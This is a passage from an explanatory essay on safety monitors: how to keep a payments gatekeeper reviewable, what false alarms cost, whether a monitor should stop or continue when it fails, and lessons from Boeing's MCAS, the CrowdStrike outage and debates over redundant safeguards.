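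These totals overstate the danger in one way. Millions of people use Linux every day, and a bug in the code for reading a clock or drawing a window is unlikely to turn a forbidden transfer into a permitted one by accident. But an attacker could steal the signing key through any kernel bug that gives control of the machine. The company can reduce this risk by running the monitor on a computer that does nothing else and accepts only one kind of message, or by building the monitor on seL4.

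The program that reads the bank's files is small but deserves suspicion, because it is new and only this company uses it. If it puts a figure in the wrong column, the rule comparing payouts with receipts fails. Reviewers who read only the dozen lines of rules will not check this program.

### Keeping the monitor reviewable

Among the practices that could keep a monitor trustworthy, proving it correct has the best evidence. The 13 bugs in the kernel's proof checker were found because somebody tried to state precisely what the checker should do. This strengthens the case for proving the payments monitor correct.

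Such proofs are easier if the rules are written in a restricted language that allows only comparisons, sums and list lookups. An automatic solver can then compare an old policy with a new one and produce an example of a transfer that only the new one permits. The person approving the change can judge that transfer instead of having to imagine the consequences of a formula. Tether's rules and the device specifications of Williams and colleagues show that short policies of this kind can work on real systems, but the interpreter that runs them needs its own proof or review.

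The company could test its reviewers by planting faults in a copy of its monitor. The blog Financial Cryptography (2013) passed on a similar challenge from the computer scientist David Wagner, who invited readers to find a bug that he and Ka-Ping Yee had put into a voting program for a study. Suppose the company plants ten faults, and the reviewers find seven of them along with two real ones. If they are equally good at finding planted and real faults, the monitor had about 2 / 0.7 ≈ 3 real faults, so one probably remains.

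Ten planted faults are too few to support a strong claim about the reviewers. Even if they found all ten, the company could be 95% confident only that they find at least 74% of such faults. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, since somebody had to think of them. The method is still worth using because it can reveal a poor review with little effort.

The reasoning for a narrow interface is clear, but there is less direct evidence for it. If each request contains only a payee number, an amount in whole cents and an order number, the monitor needs no code for currencies, dates or free text, and its reviewers needn't consider what an attacker might put in those fields. The eBPF verifier takes an entire program as input, so its reviewers have more to consider.

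The case for giving the monitor a separate owner, and for changing it slowly and recording each change, rests mostly on sound judgement. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* says that the verifier's size and frequent changes make its correctness harder to preserve, but nobody has compared it with a similar checker that changed slowly. If the team that runs the payments service also owns the monitor, the people whose work it blocks can loosen its rules. If a different team with its own manager owns it, they at least have to persuade that team. A written record of each exception shows later reviewers why it is there and when they could remove it.

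A fixed size limit has the weakest support. The advice to review 200 to 400 lines applies to a single sitting, and no experiment shows that 1,000 lines is a safe total. The limit would mainly work as an alarm. Once the monitor reached 1,000 lines, anyone adding an exception would have to delete an old one or explain to the monitor's owners why the limit should rise.

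## What extra layers cost and how they have caused harm

Shops ask for exceptions because the monitor holds back money they are owed. Nearly all transfers are harmless, so even a monitor that rarely holds back a harmless one can do so many times a day.

### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Suppose the payments company grows until it makes a million transfers a day, averaging €50 each, and raises its daily ceiling to match. One transfer a day is harmful. The monitor stops it, but also stops 0.1% of the harmless ones:

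- 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms a day
- 1,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 83 hours of checking a day

The checking would take more than ten people working eight-hour shifts. The monitor is right about 99.9% of the harmless transfers, yet 99.9% of its alarms are false. In general, if *p* is the share of transfers that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the monitor stops, and *f* the share of harmless transfers that it stops, then

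share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about one in a million. Tether, the monitor for AI agents, stopped 4.7% of harmless runs in its tests. At this volume, that rate would produce 47,000 false alarms a day. The comparison is unfair to Tether, because a run of computer commands is much harder to judge than a transfer, but it shows that a respectable test result can be unworkable in daily use.

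A fixed rule tends to stop the same kinds of transfer every day. If one furniture chain causes 600 of the 1,000 alarms, a single exception removes all 600. An AI reviewer's false alarms may follow no such pattern, which would make them harder to remove.

The company can also respond to an alarm with a milder measure than blocking the transfer until somebody checks it. In the table, 50 of the 1,000 harmless transfers are assumed to exceed €1,000.

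| Response | Harmless transfers | Staff time a day | The harmful transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block until a person has checked | 1,000 wait for a check | 83 hours | Stopped |
| Delay by a day and check the 100 largest | About 900 arrive a day late | 8 hours | Stopped if it is among the 100, or if somebody complains in time |
| Limit: pay up to €1,000 at once and check the rest | 50 arrive in two parts | 4 hours | Costs at most €1,000 |
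| Ask the receiving shop to confirm | 1,000 shops have to answer | Little | Stopped if the shop answers carefully and honestly |

Delaying a payment prevents harm only if someone checks it in the meantime. Limiting the payment works well here because most transfers are small, but the monitor then needs extra code to track the unpaid remainders. Asking shops to confirm payments moves the work to them, and a shop about to receive someone else's money has a reason to say yes. If the company asks its own staff instead, the right answer is "yes" 999 times out of 1,000, so they may stop reading the question.

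An AI reviewer could also screen the alarms before people see them. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms, people would have about 50 left to check, or about four hours of work, but it might also dismiss the real one.

### When a monitor is worth having

A monitor is worth adding if the losses it prevents exceed what it costs in false alarms, lost service, building and upkeep. For one year, the test is

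*hdL* > *nfc* + *ts* + *b*

The figures in the table are invented, and *d* is now a more cautious 80%.

| Term | Example | Can the company know it? |
|---|---|---|
| *h*: harmful transfers that nothing else would stop | 365 | Roughly, because some go unnoticed |
| *d*: share of them that the monitor stops | 80% | Seldom |
| *L*: average loss from each | €5,000 | Yes, for ordinary mistakes |
| *nf*: harmless transfers × false-alarm rate | 365,000 | Yes, from a trial |
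| *c*: cost of each false alarm | €5 | Staff time yes, lost goodwill hardly |
| *t*: hours in which a fault in the monitor halts payouts | 4 | Only after years of use |
| *s*: cost of each such hour | €50,000 | Roughly |
| *b*: building, spread over its life, and upkeep | €210,000 | Yes |

The monitor prevents losses of €1.46 million a year and costs about €2.24 million, so the company would be better off without it. If the false-alarm rate were ten times lower, the cost would fall to about €590,000, and the monitor would be well worth having. The company can measure this rate before committing by having the monitor record its verdicts for a month without blocking anything.

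However, this calculation leaves out the disaster that people usually have in mind when they propose a monitor. Suppose the payments service could send a whole day's takings, €50 million, to the wrong accounts. If this would happen once in 20 years, a monitor that stops 80% of such events saves another €2 million a year on average, which justifies even the version with too many false alarms. If it would happen once in 200 years, the monitor saves another €200,000 a year, and that version still loses money. A program that AI systems wrote last spring is too new for anyone to have the records needed to tell which rate is right.

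An average is also a poor guide to a loss that would close the company, because the company might sensibly pay more than the average to avoid it. *L* should include losses to shops and shoppers, although the company doing the calculation may be inclined to leave them out. For a sandbox, the costs should also include slower running.

The damage a safeguard might itself cause is the hardest drawback to estimate. Four hours of lost service a year is a reasonable guess for a monitor that occasionally crashes, but two well-documented cases were far worse.

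### One sensor and a command that repeated

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall and in tight manoeuvres, they made the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software. It was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). When a sensor indicated a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

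MCAS had the same power as a monitor that can replace commands, although it did not supervise another program. It moved a control surface based on one measurement, without the pilots' approval.

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), describes how MCAS contributed:

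1. One sensor gave a false reading that the angle was too steep. On the Indonesian aircraft, an earlier repair had left the sensor miscalibrated.
2. MCAS relied on that sensor alone, so it pushed the nose down.
3. The pilots pressed a switch to tilt the stabilizer back. When they released the switch, MCAS reset itself.
4. Five seconds later the reading was still false, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

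MCAS did not account for how far the stabilizer had already moved, so its commands added up. Eventually the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

MCAS was dangerous because its design let a single unchecked sensor trigger a powerful command that the software could repeat without limit. Unlike the monitor in Sha's Simplex architecture, Boeing's design did not check whether the aircraft could still recover after each command.

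The pilots were the remaining safeguard, but Boeing had not advised airlines to train them on MCAS, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*. The cockpit alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two angle sensors worked only if the airline had also chosen an optional display. According to CBS News, Boeing's 2012 test data showed that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer later asked about repeated activations, and another employee questioned the reliance on a single sensor.

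*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames the crashes on the design flaw, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once for each steep-angle event, and it has to stop while the pilots still have enough control to manoeuvre. Another monitor now checks the stabilizer commands from the flight computers and shuts down erroneous ones. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out that little in MCAS had to change to make a false activation harmless. The FAA still spent more than 60,000 hours over 22 months reviewing Boeing's changes, because it also had to examine the systems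 around MCAS, the procedures and the training.

### A security update that stopped millions of computers

CrowdStrike's security monitor, Falcon, watches for attacks on a computer and can block malicious programs. On Windows, part of it runs as a driver in the operating system's kernel. On July 19, 2024, an update to Falcon's rules crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that many of them crashed again each time they restarted.

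Falcon receives new rules as data files, which an interpreter in the monitor applies. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one type of rule, which was defined with 21 fields although the monitor's code supplied values for only 20. Until July, every rule of this type had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the interpreter never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there. When the interpreter tried to check it, it read past the end of the list into invalid memory. Because this happened in the kernel, it crashed the whole computer instead of just one program.

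CrowdStrike had several checks that could have caught the mistake. A validator examined the new rules, but it used the same definition and also expected 21 values. The 12 fixed automated test cases all accepted anything in the last field. The validator and the tests shared the mistaken assumption, so this was a common-cause failure. The interpreter also didn't check that a value existed before trying to read it.

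Falcon became a hazard because CrowdStrike sent new rules to customers' machines without a staged rollout, even though a fault in handling those rules could crash the machine. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in every 1,000 of the machines that crashed, about 8,500 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company treated the rules as configuration data, not code. Each new version of the monitor went through Microsoft's certification tests with the rules current at that time, but later rules reached the same interpreter without those tests. A company runs a similar risk if it reviews its monitor's 1,000 lines of code and then changes the monitor's tables of limits and payees every day.

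CrowdStrike had reasons for both parts of this choice. New attacks appear quickly, and customers want protection against them the same day. From inside the kernel, Falcon can observe activity across the whole system, block harmful files as they are written and start early enough to catch programs that would otherwise launch before it. Complete mediation often requires a privileged position like this, but a fault there does more damage. The payments monitor avoids some of this danger because it runs on its own machine. If it crashes, payouts stop, but the payments service keeps its records and can still take orders.

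About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by July 29. CrowdStrike had added the missing check on July 25, and it has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when updates arrive.

### Stopping or continuing when the monitor fails

A monitor "fails closed" if the actions it controls stop when it fails, and "fails open" if they continue unchecked. The redesigned MCAS fails open because it switches itself off if the sensors disagree, and the pilots fly without it. This is reasonable because, according to Leeham News, MCAS is useful but not necessary for flying the aircraft. By contrast, the faulty Falcon update stopped everything on the affected machines, including work unrelated to security.

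In the payments example, stopping for four hours costs €200,000, while the monitor prevents only about €670 of ordinary losses in an average four hours. Ordinary losses alone therefore don't justify stopping when the monitor crashes. But an attacker may have crashed it to send transfers past it, and stopping is worth the cost if more than about one crash in 250 would otherwise lead to the €50 million loss.

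Even if the company wanted to keep sending payments while the gatekeeper was down, it couldn't easily do so. The bank accepts only the gatekeeper's signature, so failing open would require a second key. If the payments service could reach that key, it could bypass the gatekeeper even when the gatekeeper was working, and complete mediation would be lost. A safer compromise is a second, simpler gatekeeper on another machine, whose key the bank accepts only for small transfers up to a low daily total. Most shops would then get their money, and the bank would enforce the limits even if the second gatekeeper had a fault.

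The choice also determines who is harmed. If payouts stop, much of the harm falls on shops, some of which may be unable to pay their staff on time. If payouts continue, the company bears the loss for any misdirected money it can repay, and the shops bear the rest. In a hospital, stopping a prescribing program delays every patient's drugs, while continuing without the allergy check puts a few patients in serious danger. A supplier that loses customers over each outage but doesn't pay for each injury has a reason to make the program fail open even where that is worse for patients. The people who could be harmed should therefore have a say in the decision before the monitor goes into use.

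Some failures are harder to recognise than a software crash. If the bank's file of receipts arrives empty, the rule that no payout may exceed the money received will refuse every payout. The gatekeeper is running correctly on false data, as MCAS did when its sensor failed. It should treat an empty or unusually short file as a failure and alert a person, so that staff don't mistake the refusals for fraud.

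### How people respond to an extra safeguard

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the plants less secure. There are three ways this could happen:

- *Common-mode error.* An added part can bring a fault that disables everything. A second engine helps an aircraft fly if the other one stops, but each extra engine is also another one that could catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Among guards, the equivalent is a new recruit who secretly works for the attackers.
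- *Social shirking.* People check less carefully if they know that others are checking too.
- *Overcompensation.* People who feel safer take more risks.

Don Norman, a writer on design, adds a fourth in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). If a safeguard gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers will defeat it. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too long to remember. At the payments company, a conscientious employee who wants shops to have their money before the weekend might split a €14,000 payout into two transfers to stay under the limit.

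These arguments are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. As an example of shirking, Norman cites the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, yet it crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. The case fits the theory, but nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have caught the mistake.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan that no public data showed how strong these effects are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The chance that at least one guard succeeds peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, six guards succeed about 91% of the time. The same idea therefore supports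 either two guards or six, depending on an untested assumption. Bunn adds that a larger force can do things a small one can't, such as assign two people to every critical task. The payments company could likewise require two employees to approve each change to the monitor's rules.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* uses a computer model to simulate all three of Sagan's effects. Only common-mode error reduced security on its own. Shirking wasted guards and made common-mode errors worse, and overcompensation left the system with more risky facilities to protect. However, the model's numbers are assumptions, such as treating 12 guards at a site that needs 10 as being only as strong as 8.4.

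There is some evidence that software reviewers shirk when AI also reviews the code. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers searched less widely when they started from an AI review. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented less often as AI review spread, but their workload had also grown, so the AI reviews may not have been the reason.

There is also evidence that people switch off alarms, as some F-16 pilots did. It comes from accounts by people in the field, not a controlled comparison, but it is specific, and the designers of the aircraft's ground-collision system based their priorities on it.

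Nobody seems to have measured whether programmers take less care over a large program because it has a monitor. Norman asserts that drivers with seat belts drive faster, but gives no figures. Aviation standards openly allow less demanding checks on a program if it has a suitable monitor.

A company can calculate how much of a reduction in testing a monitor can offset. Suppose a monitor stops 99% of dangerous transfers. If the company then tests the payments service so much less that the service produces ten times as many, losses from dangerous transfers fall by a factor of ten instead of 100. If the service produces 100 times as many, losses are the same as before the monitor was added. Errors that no rule covers, such as statements emailed to the wrong shop, also become ten or 100 times as common, and the monitor doesn't stop them.

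### How defenders would keep a monitor from doing damage

Defenders of monitors can answer that Boeing and CrowdStrike later fixed their designs with ordinary precautions, which others can adopt from the start.

Limiting MCAS's authority would have prevented its worst failures. The payments gatekeeper should be able to refuse a transfer, but not reverse past payments or change a shop's balance, even when the balance looks wrong. A wrong refusal delays one payout, while an error introduced into a balance could affect the next hundred decisions that depend on it.

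Staged updates limit how much damage a bad rule can do. The company can run each new rule beside the old ones for a week and record which transfers it would have stopped, then apply it to one transfer in 100 before applying it to all. A week is too long to wait during a fraud, so the company could allow emergency rules that take effect at once, provided they only refuse certain payees and expire after a day.

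Recorded overrides address Norman's objection. If an employee can release a blocked payout under their own name and with a written reason, they have less need to find a way around the monitor. The records also show which rules cause the most trouble. But overrides need their own limit, because otherwise a tired or dishonest employee can make any payout that the monitor stops the payments service from making. An override is also useless to people who don't know about it or have no time to use it, as the pilots' experience with MCAS showed.

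Regular trials show whether the monitor still works. American nuclear plants stage mock attacks on themselves, and after 2001 their regulator required these about every three years instead of about every eight, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*. The guards know when a test is taking place, but Bunn still values the tests because they have exposed weaknesses that plants could then fix. He would also use them to collect the missing data on how the number of guards affects the guards' performance.

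Trials matter most for faults that nobody would otherwise notice. Suppose the monitor silently stops enforcing a rule once every ten years on average. With one trial a year, the fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so the rule is unenforced 5% of the time. Monthly trials reduce that to about 0.4%. In each trial, staff simply have the payments service request a forbidden transfer and confirm that the monitor refuses it. The payee should be an account the company owns, in case the monitor signs the transfer.
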